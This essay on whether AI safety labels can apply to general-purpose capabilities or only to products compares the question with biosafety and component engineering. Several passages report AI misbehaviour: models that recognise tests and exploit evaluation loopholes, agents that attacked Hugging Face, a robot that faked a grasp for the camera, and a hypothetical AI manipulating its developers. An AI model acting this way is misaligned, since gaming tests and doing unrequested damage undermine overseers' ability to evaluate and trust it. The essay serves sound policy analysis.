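# Can safety categories apply to general-purpose AI capabilities, or only to products?

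## Safety categories and the things they can be attached to

A safety category is a label, such as "high-risk", that triggers duties or restrictions for whatever carries it. Regulators have mostly given such labels to things with a known job. A drug treats a stated illness and a lift carries people between floors, so an inspector can ask how each might fail at its job. General-purpose AI has no single job. In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. People disagree about whether a safety category can apply to what such a model can do, or only to the products that others build from it.

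Suppose three people use the same model. A shop owner asks for a marketing email, a patient describes chest pains and asks whether to see a doctor, and a programmer pastes in some code and asks where its security flaws are. A regulator who wants to label something here "high-risk" has to decide what to label. The email looks harmless. Bad medical advice can injure someone, though how badly depends on who reads it and whether a doctor checks it. The request about security flaws might come from a maintainer who wants to repair the software or a thief who wants to break in, and both could type the same words. The model that wrote the email can also find software flaws, even if the shop owner never asks it to.

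### The terms

A general-purpose model is a trained AI model that performs many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. A system is a model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and user interface. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access, that limit what users can obtain from the model. A product is a system that someone offers to users for a stated range of uses. The three people above might be using three products (an email assistant, a symptom checker and a code scanner) or one chatbot. The chatbot fits the definition of a product awkwardly because its stated range of uses covers almost everything.

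The distinction between model and system is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model, the general-purpose system that contains it, and the narrow end application, in terms close to those of the EU AI Act. But they accept that a model can often serve as a general-purpose system once its developer has trained it to follow instructions and added a chat window. They treat GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as both a model and a general-purpose system.

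A product's intended purpose is the use its maker states for it, and most product safety law depends on that statement. A company that sells a symptom checker to patients has declared a medical purpose, while one that sells access to a general-purpose model has declared very little about what the model is for.

A capability is what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe capabilities "crudely" as a performance ceiling, and add that deployment conditions, such as a change in the inputs a model receives, affect how close the model comes to that ceiling. Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. A model that almost always declines to write attack software has a low propensity to write it. If a patient user can still get the model to write it, the model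 has the capability, which a count of refusals would miss. Many capabilities, such as flaw-finding, are dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards.

Hazard and risk are the pair that people most often confuse. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is in given circumstances. The distinction is standard in laboratory safety. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), a guide for people who work with infectious material, illustrates it with a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. WHO writes that the vial poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a vial can break and WHO's own definition of risk includes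 the likelihood of such accidents. But nobody can determine the risk from the virus alone.

In this usage, a capability is a hazard, and "high-risk capability" is a loose way of saying "capability that would be high-risk in some circumstances". Whether capabilities should be labelled is still an open question, because safety rules routinely label hazards, as the biology discussed below shows.

### Four places to put the label

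A regulator could attach a safety category to a capability. A category for finding software flaws, for example, would apply to that skill above some level in any model that had it, but not to drafting emails. Several AI companies did something similar in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are a formal version of this practice. But a developer releases all of a model's capabilities together, so safeguards meant for one skill have to be added to a system that also writes emails.

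A label on the model as a whole covers all three of the morning's tasks. "Frontier model" is one such label. Barrett and colleagues use it for the largest and most capable general-purpose models, which people typically identify by size, by the data or computing power used in training, or by the resulting capabilities. Such a label is fairly simple to administer. But the marketing email now comes from a "high-risk" model too, and although that label is accurate, the shop owner can't learn anything about the email from it.

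If safety categories apply to products used in particular settings, a symptom checker is high-risk and an email assistant is not, even if both run on the same model. Drugs and lifts are categorised this way. The category matches the potential harm closely when the maker has stated a use, but less well when a patient skips the symptom checker and asks a general chatbot the same question.

Finally, a safety category could be attached to the organisation responsible. Barrett and colleagues address their guidance to all organisations that develop general-purpose models, whatever their size, including those that only use a model internally, because internal use carries many of the same risks, such as misuse by people with access. Company-level commitments have also become more common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models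 improve. A category attached to an organisation gives little information about any one task, but it identifies someone who can respond to regulators.

### How biosafety splits the job

Biologists have worked with a version of this problem for decades, and they use two separate scales. One scale, risk groups, classifies the pathogen. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defines four risk groups in its April 2024 guidelines for research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable or preventable. Group 4 agents, such as Ebola, cause serious or lethal disease that usually cannot be treated or prevented.

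Biosafety levels classify a laboratory's containment, meaning its working practices, equipment and building. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from an association of biosafety professionals, lists what each level adds to the one below. Level 1 consists of gloves, hand-washing and a sign on the door. At level 2, staff use a safety cabinet for anything that might splash or create an aerosol. Level 3 laboratories have two self-closing doors in a row and air that flows inward. At level 4, staff may work in full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower on the way out.

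Both scales run from one to four, but an agent's risk group doesn't by itself determine the biosafety level, which also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. WHO acknowledges in the foreword to its manual that classifying agents and laboratories this way, as its own earlier editions did, led to the "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. HIV, for example, belongs to Risk Group 3, but the containment it requires varies with the work. NIH recommends level 2 for handling blood-contaminated clinical specimens. Growing the virus in research quantities requires a level 2 facility with level 3 practices and equipment, and industrial volumes require a level 3 facility.

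Anthrax shows that a label on the agent can greatly understate the danger people have in mind. NIH lists the bacterium in Risk Group 2, which is for agents whose disease is "rarely serious". *Agent Summary Statements*, the pathogen-by-pathogen advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends biosafety level 2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample and level 3 for production quantities, high concentrations or powders from contaminated places. It also gives a death rate of 80% or more for untreated inhalation anthrax. The risk group probably reflects the more typical skin infections, which make up more than 95% of human cases and kill fewer than 1% of treated patients. A bioterrorist would try to cause the inhaled form.

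Biosafety still classifies the hazard itself, and that classification sets a default that evidence about the particular work can change. Anyone in the United States who possesses, stores or transfers the anthrax bacterium must register with the federal government, whatever they plan to do with it. Researchers also have less freedom to depart from the risk group as the hazard grows. Under the NIH guidelines, experiments that introduce recombinant genetic material into Group 2 or Group 3 agents "usually" take place at the matching containment level, while those with Group 4 agents "shall" take place at level 4. Researchers who transfer DNA from a Group 4 agent into a harmless microbe may drop to level 2, but only after they demonstrate that the fragment is totally and irreversibly defective; otherwise level 4 applies.

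CDC likewise treats its pathogen summaries as a starting point, because they cannot fully account for a sample's size or concentration or for a change in virulence. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the CDC advisory handbook that contains the summaries, names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle in the foreword.

The newest American rules classify research by its possible outcomes rather than by the pathogen or the laboratory. In a policy dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious consequences for society could follow. The outcomes include greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*,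 describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The policy also restricts funding by who does the work and where, barring it for life sciences research in a "country of concern" and for such research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Purely computational work, including the development of models and software, is exempt unless it involves such an entity.

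The four things an AI label can be attached to therefore have rough counterparts in biology. A capability is something like transmissibility, a model is something like a pathogen, and a product in its setting resembles a procedure in a particular laboratory. In both fields, a label can also be attached to an organisation of concern.

The comparison weakens in two places. A known strain's properties are fairly stable, while a model's abilities can keep growing after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from later refinement and from letting models use more computing power as they answer. Biosafety levels also apply to a laboratory, and there is no equivalent place to classify once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer cannot then shut down the systems other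 people build with those weights.

### Three tests for a category

Whatever a category attaches to, it has to do some work, and three tests help to judge whether it can.

Someone must be able to measure, before any harm occurs, whether a given thing belongs in the category. The measurement need not be perfect. Laboratories rely every day on risk assessment, which NIH calls "ultimately a subjective process". But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which pathogens do not do, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Unreliable measurement is a reason to distrust the category label, but the danger still matters, and Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.

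The category must also track harm, so that things inside it cause more or worse harm than things outside it. The NIH risk groups show how a category can fall short. They put anthrax in Risk Group 2, and they are based on risk to healthy adults, leaving out pregnancy and weakened immunity. Whether a category tracks harm also depends on which harms count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover every kind of harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophes. By that standard, a category based on the ability to find security flaws might track break-ins quite well but miss a biased hiring tool altogether.

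Finally, somebody must be able to act on the label. Barrett and colleagues would assign each risk-management task to the organisations with enough information and ability to act usefully, or with substantially more of either than others in the chain. The model's developer can test for flaw-finding skill and filter suspicious requests. It probably doesn't know that a particular clinic passes the symptom checker's answers to patients without a doctor's review, and the clinic, which does know, cannot retrain the model.

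A category can pass one test and do badly on another. A developer can look up how much computing power went into training and act on that number, but it is only indirectly linked to harm. A symptom checker's intended purpose is easy to establish and a decent guide to what could go wrong, but a general chatbot has almost no intended purpose.

There are two main positions on what a safety category can apply to. On the first, safety is a property of a use, so a category such as "high-risk" makes sense only for a product in its setting. On the second, some capabilities are hazardous enough across their foreseeable uses that a category can apply to them, or to the model that has them, before anyone knows what the product will be.

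## The argument that safety depends on use, and the replies

An influential argument that safety depends on use compares an AI model to an electric motor. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the online-course company Coursera, made this argument to a US Senate forum in 2023 in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He concludes that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" work, which assesses a system in its context of use, as traditional safety engineering does, from "upstream" work, which looks for dangers in a model that go beyond any particular application. In these terms, Ng wants only downstream rules.

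### Motors, blenders and cars

Ng begins by calling AI a general-purpose technology, economists' term for one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the usual example, has so many uses that people struggle to say what it is good for, and Ng thinks the same is true of AI.

He then separates technologies from applications. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. A regulator can work out what might go wrong with a blender, such as fingers getting near the blades, and write a rule about it. A motor alone gives the regulator nothing so specific to write a rule about. On this view, an AI model in a company's data centre is still technology, "essentially a piece of math", as long as no customer can reach it, even if engineers are testing it. It becomes an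 application when engineers build it into software for a purpose such as medical diagnosis.

A White House executive order had recently used the amount of computation behind a model to judge its risk. Ng objects that this is like regulating motors by their horsepower. He accepts that a 100-horsepower motor, which could drive a car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor from a powerful blender. But either motor could go into a dangerous medical device, run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. Similarly, both small and large AI models can give bad medical advice. Ng therefore thinks governments should regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons.

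Although these examples show that a small motor can be dangerous, horsepower may still help a regulator judge risk, as Ng's concession about the larger motor suggests. Someone who knew nothing else about two motors would be right to examine the bigger one more closely. How much more closely depends on how strongly size correlates with damage, which we can't learn from an analogy.

The comparison with motors also fits computing power better than capability. Horsepower doesn't indicate what job a machine will do, whereas a test of whether a model can break into real software measures something close to the harm. A motor also contributes only rotation to a guided bomb, and the builder has to supply everything else. A capable model might supply the plan and much of the other work.

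Ng proposes sorting applications into tiers, modeled on American workplace rules that require more of large employers than of small ones. An application's tier would depend partly on its nature, since a medical device can kill and a chat system mostly risks misinforming people, and partly on how many people use it. In his view, a company whose AI chats with 100 million users creates far more risk than a research project with 100 test users, and should disclose more.

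Ng would put a chat system with 100 million users in a high tier without knowing what anyone asks it. This fits oddly with the rest of the argument, because such a system has no particular purpose and the number of users reveals little about any single conversation. Reach is a sensible guide to harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation, but a poor guide to harms that require only one determined person, because a thief with a private copy of a model could cause them as its only user.

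In 2024 Ng added the argument that regulating a general-purpose technology can deprive society of useful products. He was responding to SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated large AI models. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he asked readers to imagine a law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor. Manufacturers would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Society might lose some guided bombs, but it would also lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. He added in Time magazine that no provider of a technology can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. That seems right, and it is a strong objection to any law that demands such a guarantee. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to test for a particular ability or watch for obvious thieves, because they can do both without foreseeing every use. Governor Newsom vetoed the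 bill, and Ng repeated in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that its basic mistake was to regulate technology rather than applications.

Ng has kept to this position. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported in September that Ng dismissed the latest warnings much as he had in 2023. But he accepts that AI poses real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wants companies to improve their testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that in October he told an audience in New Delhi that nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall. At the same event he compared AI to aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems.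 He also gave OpenAI credit for taking the security of its AI agents more seriously after some of them attacked Hugging Face, a code-hosting platform.

That is praise for a developer's work on a system with no single purpose. By 2026, Ng seems to object mainly to regulation and alarm, and much less to the idea that a developer can make the technology itself safer.

### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 with a different argument. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, is mainly about misuse. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

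Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email itself can be quite ordinary, such as a request to open an attached file because a project has an urgent deadline. Only the file is harmful, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the model. A developer who wanted to be certain that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing any emails, including marketing copy for a shop owner.

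Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in more frightening cases. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also think the laboratory work is the hard part, a claim researchers have since begun to test by experiment. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They therefore argue that defences should mostly sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

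I would rank this above the motor analogy if only one could be kept, some readers may feel, because it identifies a mechanism.

The mechanism depends on a person assembling the crime while the model handles one piece. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to watch for abilities that include an automated attack that scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, extracts information and hides its traces. A system that did all of this would have access to every step of the crime. Attackers could still split the work into innocent-looking requests, so a model with more context would make misuse harder without ending it.

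The essay allows exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. A developer can therefore block those images only by having the model refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that blanket refusal is worthwhile, because society loses much less from it than from a refusal to write emails.

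That correction, though made in a footnote, is important because it means a model-level restriction can be sensible even when the model lacks context, provided that little is lost by giving up the harmless uses it blocks. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, makes a closely related point in a reply from May 2024, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either.

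The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write "with a few exceptions" and deny that work on models is useless, so much of the disagreement is about how many exceptions there are. O'Keefe also changes the question slightly, from where safety resides to where an intervention would help, which is more useful for someone deciding where to attach a safety category. He has continued to work on the design of AI itself, and in May 2025 he and three co-authors released a paper on AI that follows the law.

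Later technical work partly supports both sides. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three places to limit what a model can do: its training data, its internal weights, and the guardrails around it after deployment. Each has characteristic failures when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. But it also lists dual-use knowledge as an unsolved problem. As with phishing, a developer can't delete the knowledge behind a harmful act if harmless acts need the same knowledge.

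### Marginal risk

If most defences are outside the model, the dangers of a new model depend on what attackers could already do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond that of existing models and non-AI technology, taking existing defences into account. In 2024, they and their colleagues judged that openly released models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from non-consensual intimate imagery.

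The 2024 flaw-finding estimate quickly became outdated. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown software flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Reports through most of 2025 counted such flaws in single or double digits, but Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how, two months later, Anthropic restricted access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. These developments don't show that the 2024 judgement was wrong at the time. But marginal risk is specific to a model and a date, so a category based on it needs regular revision.

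Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, that anyone could download them, and that defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. They now grant that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. But they put the gap between the most capable closed models and models that anyone can download at a few months, so a restriction would gain only that much time. They would use it to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves now.

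Ng had argued more simply in 2023 that the defender has the advantage when flaws become easier to find. He allowed for one realistic exception, a nation state that uses advanced AI against a regional bank with nothing comparable. The exception may be large, since most organisations are more like the bank than like Microsoft. O'Keefe argued in another May 2024 post that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defenders.

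Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay also makes a proposal that is closer to capability thresholds than its title suggests. They want to keep red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a model, and use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer with no way to prevent its model from hacking would be better off not knowing the model had that ability. Under this proposal, someone would measure a model's dangerous abilities before an attacker used them, and the result would prompt action. This is very nearly a safety category for a capability, except that the duties fall on defenders instead of the developer.

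### Computers, pens and the moment when harm begins

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, makes a more sweeping version of the argument that safety depends on use. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he compares general-purpose models to computers and pens. Nobody can ensure that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. Howard argues that the only way to prevent misuse of such a device is to keep people from using it directly and offer them a narrow service instead, as OpenAI did when it gave the public ChatGPT but not the underlying GPT-4 model.

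Howard mainly worries that restricting access to models could eventually make a small group more powerful than any state. People inside the companies would keep full access, which he considers vastly more powerful than any restricted service, and others would try to get it through theft, bribery or training their own models. He would prefer to regulate high-risk applications, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the infrastructure itself. For instance, if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he thinks it would be easier to secure all the printers than to restrict the world's computers.

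This argument assumes that capability is a fact about the model, since otherwise full access would confer no special power. It therefore doesn't imply that capability labels are meaningless. Howard objects that governments would make things worse by acting on the label. That is a serious objection to licensing, which would limit who may build advanced models, but it hardly applies to a rule that developers publish their test results.

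Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers and causes no harm until someone uses it. Ng's description of a model in a data centre as a piece of mathematics suggests something similar. Korzekwa (2023) had disputed this view in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, a few months before Howard wrote. Product safety rules generally assume that harm comes after release, as with a faulty brake line, which is no danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa argues that a sufficiently capable AI could cause harm during development, by exploiting weaknesses in its hardware or manipulating the people who work on it, and that developers might not notice.

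Howard could reply that a model connected to tools is already in use. But developers connect models to tools while building and testing them, so if that counts as use, it begins before there is a product for a regulator to inspect. In 2023 Korzekwa based the case for harm during development mostly on expectations about future systems, along with small examples such as a game-playing program that exploited a glitch to raise its score. The attack on Hugging Face that Ng discussed makes it easier to see how software agents can do damage that nobody requested.

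Korzekwa also complains that nobody can reliably evaluate safety in a finished AI. In one experiment, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, a researcher tested simulated organisms in a separate environment to remove those that replicated too fast, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating there. These were small systems, but Bengio and colleagues found that current models more often distinguish tests from real use, which supports the same conclusion.

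Unreliable tests are a problem for both the use-based view and its opponents. If an inspector can't trust a test of a general model, a test of the symptom checker built on it may also mislead, although the narrower product gives the inspector fewer situations to check. People who fear AI and want to regulate it as a product face the same problem. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told Canadian parliamentarians that AI companies, like companies in other powerful industries, should have to convince independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. But the experts' judgments would be only as reliable as their tests. Korzekwa thinks such rules may be a useful part of a wider approach.

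### Standards, and uses that nobody has listed

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, accepts much of the premise that safety depends on use but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his example, an engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and the rod then passes or fails for a given application. A language model has no comparable specification of what it must do, what it must never do and where people may use it. Manheim concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what it is safe for, checking it against a relevant standard and warning against other uses.

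Ng would agree that safety is relative to an application. But he sees the lack of a stated use as a reason to wait until there is an application to regulate, while Manheim sees it as a reason to withhold the word "safe". Manheim's usage does stretch "unsafe" to cover "unverified". Rating a rod gives people a reason to trust it but doesn't make it any stronger. In a later comment on *AI safety “thought” is more-or-less evenly distributed*, Manheim explained that he was addressing people outside the AI safety field, and that he thinks evaluations and red teaming are a great idea.

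His standard would be hard to meet for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The same objection applies to Ng, who acknowledges in his remark about electricity that the uses can't all be listed. A government that regulates only the applications it has thought of will have no rules for the others. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 white paper that Howard's essay criticises, argues similarly that AI capabilities can improve unpredictably, and that rules for particular sectors would probably leave some severe risks uncovered. The journalist Derek Thompson revived the worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his view, AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know what risks will emerge.

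Kapoor and Narayanan answer that resilience doesn't require a list. Better patching helps against any attacker, and screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not the customer used AI. This is a good answer for harms that pass through a known bottleneck. But resilience is slower than restricting a single company, and they concede that the US government has a poor record at the ordinary policymaking it requires.

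A narrow product avoids the listing problem. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that if a system can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how intelligent the model inside is. This is true of the hot dog system, but it doesn't show that the same model is safe when someone else can access it directly.

### Expected harm, with invented numbers

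A simple formula helps to separate what depends on the model from what depends on its use. Call each combination of user, purpose and surrounding safeguards a setting. The expected harm from one task is then

expected harm = sum over all settings of (chance of the setting × harm the model does there)

Proponents of the use-based view emphasise that the chances of harm can vary enormously from one product to another. A label on the model can describe only the possible harms, so it is useful when knowing them is enough to draw some conclusion about the total risk.

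Suppose that there are three models and three settings. The figures below are invented, and give the average damage per task in dollars.

| Model | Marketing email | Medical answer with no doctor's review | Attempted break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Flaw-finder | 0 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Careless | 8 | 20 | 10 |

Developers could offer each model as an email tool, as a supervised chatbot or as published weights. The email tool handles only emails. The chatbot handles 90% emails and 10% medical questions, on the generous assumption that its safeguards stop every break-in. With published weights, 90% of tasks are emails, 9.99% are medical questions and 0.01%, or one in 10,000, are break-ins. For the flaw-finder with published weights, the sum is 0.9 × $0 + 0.0999 × $1 + 0.0001 × $50,000, or about $5.10. The other totals are calculated the same way.

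| Model | Email tool | Supervised chatbot | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0 | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| Flaw-finder | $0 | $0.10 | $5.10 |
| Careless | $8.00 | $9.20 | $9.20 |

A label on the careless model is informative because the model does harm in every one of these settings. Its average harm is at least $8 in any mixture of them, so a regulator doesn't need to know the product to label the model.

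The flaw-finder is the disputed case. In the email tool and the chatbot it is exactly as harmful as the ordinary model, so customers would learn nothing about either product from a "high-risk" label. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can reduce the share of break-ins to zero. Break-ins alone would then cause an average of $5 of harm per task across all tasks, or $5 million per million tasks, compared with $10,000 per million for the ordinary model. The label is therefore very useful for deciding whether to publish the weights. It also has some value for the chatbot if the safeguards are imperfect. If they miss one break-in in ten, the flaw-finder does another $0.50 of harm per task.

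The calculation can also include Ng's point about defenders. If one task in a hundred is a maintainer's repair that prevents $500 of damage, publication saves $5 per task on average, which roughly cancels out the average harm. A government might still object, because the people who lose $50,000 may well not be the people whose software gets repaired.

Marginal risk is the damage expected if a model is released minus the damage expected if it isn't. If the ordinary model is the best that thieves can otherwise get, publishing the flaw-finder adds $49,900 to the damage from each break-in, or $4.99 per task. If an equally skilled model is already free to download, publishing the flaw-finder adds almost nothing. Its capability hasn't changed, so the label is still accurate, but the label is no longer a good reason to restrict that particular model.

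In 2023, Ng used a similar calculation to estimate the chance of extinction from AI over a century. He multiplied a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue by a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone, and got one in ten million. He called the estimate hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. Multiplying is correct only if each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and a system capable enough to go rogue successfully might also be unusually good at evading the others. So the estimate depends on what the model can do as well as on the setting.

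The formula also shows how much expected damage could be left out when nobody can list all the settings. Suppose 1% of tasks fall into settings no one has thought of, and tests suggest that the ordinary model could do at most $100 of damage in any of them. The missing part of the sum is then no more than $1 per task. For the flaw-finder, the same reasoning allows up to $500 per task. Knowing a model's capabilities is therefore most valuable when its uses are unknown, as long as the tests have found the capabilities that matter.

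## How safety engineers assess a component before its use is known

Companies that make microchips, switches and motors often do not know what their customers will build. Safety engineers generally think of safety as belonging to a whole system in its setting, but they still assess such parts. They write down their assumptions about the setting and make someone else responsible for checking them.

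### Why the setting comes first

McDermid and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, so the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone works on it and switch it back on from a safe distance. An engineer who didn't know where the robot would be used would not know which precaution mattered more.

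Engineers find such precautions through hazard analysis. They can start with a dangerous situation, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace its possible causes, down to a stuck valve or a failed resistor. Or they can start with the ways each part might fail and work out the consequences.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association, uses the example of a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. An error in the software that processes the car's speed is dangerous here only because the lock depends on that speed. If the software reports movement when the car is parked, the lock stays open and nobody gets hurt, but if it reports zero when the car is moving, the steering wheel locks. The engineers therefore require the software to check that the incoming message is intact before passing on a speed of zero.

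A system can also do harm when nothing fails. Carmakers now examine the "safety of the intended function", or whether a system is safe when it works as designed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, since what they intended may itself lead to harm. A model that finds security flaws is most dangerous when it works well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, therefore lists dual-use capabilities as hazards and then traces what would have to happen next. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability. The event (the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent) and the consequence (mass injury and death) occur outside the model.

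Engineers specify the conditions in which a machine may operate, called its operational design domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road layout, speed limits and weather. Khlaaf points out that a driving system safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm.

Safety engineers then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The safety claim includes the limits on the system's use. For instance, the main claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is that a system will avoid unacceptable risks while it operates "within its defined scope".

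AI companies have begun to write safety cases too, but Feakins and colleagues object that the companies mostly argue, at the point of release, that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument for its safety. The developer of a general-purpose model also makes decisions that affect safety long before any product exists, such as what to leave out of the training data, and those decisions belong in the safety case.

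### A part with assumptions attached

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows suppliers to develop a "safety element out of context", a part meant for several vehicles that the supplier knows little about.

A supplier that wants to sell the speed-processing software from the steering lock to several carmakers first assumes a use, such as a lock that must never engage in a moving car. It derives requirements for the software from that use and chooses how rigorously to develop and test the software. It must also make assumptions about the rest of the car, perhaps that every speed message carries a sequence number, so that the software can detect missing messages. The supplier then builds the software, gathers evidence that it meets the assumed requirements, and lists all the assumptions in a safety manual.

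ZVEI explains that the carmaker, as the integrator, must then compare the assumed requirements with those of the actual car and make sure that the car meets the assumptions of use. If there is a mismatch, it must either add safety measures or conclude that the part is unsuitable. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chipmaker's safety documentation, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

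When a component's use is not yet known, its supplier's safety claims are conditional. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write such claims as contracts. Each contract guarantees some behaviour if the component's surroundings meet certain assumptions. They separate guarantees that must hold wherever the component is used from those that hold only in some settings. They tried the method on software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position, which they reused in two construction machines. The accuracy of a calculation, for example, may depend on the machine's physical properties, so a guarantee of accuracy would apply only to machines with the assumed properties.

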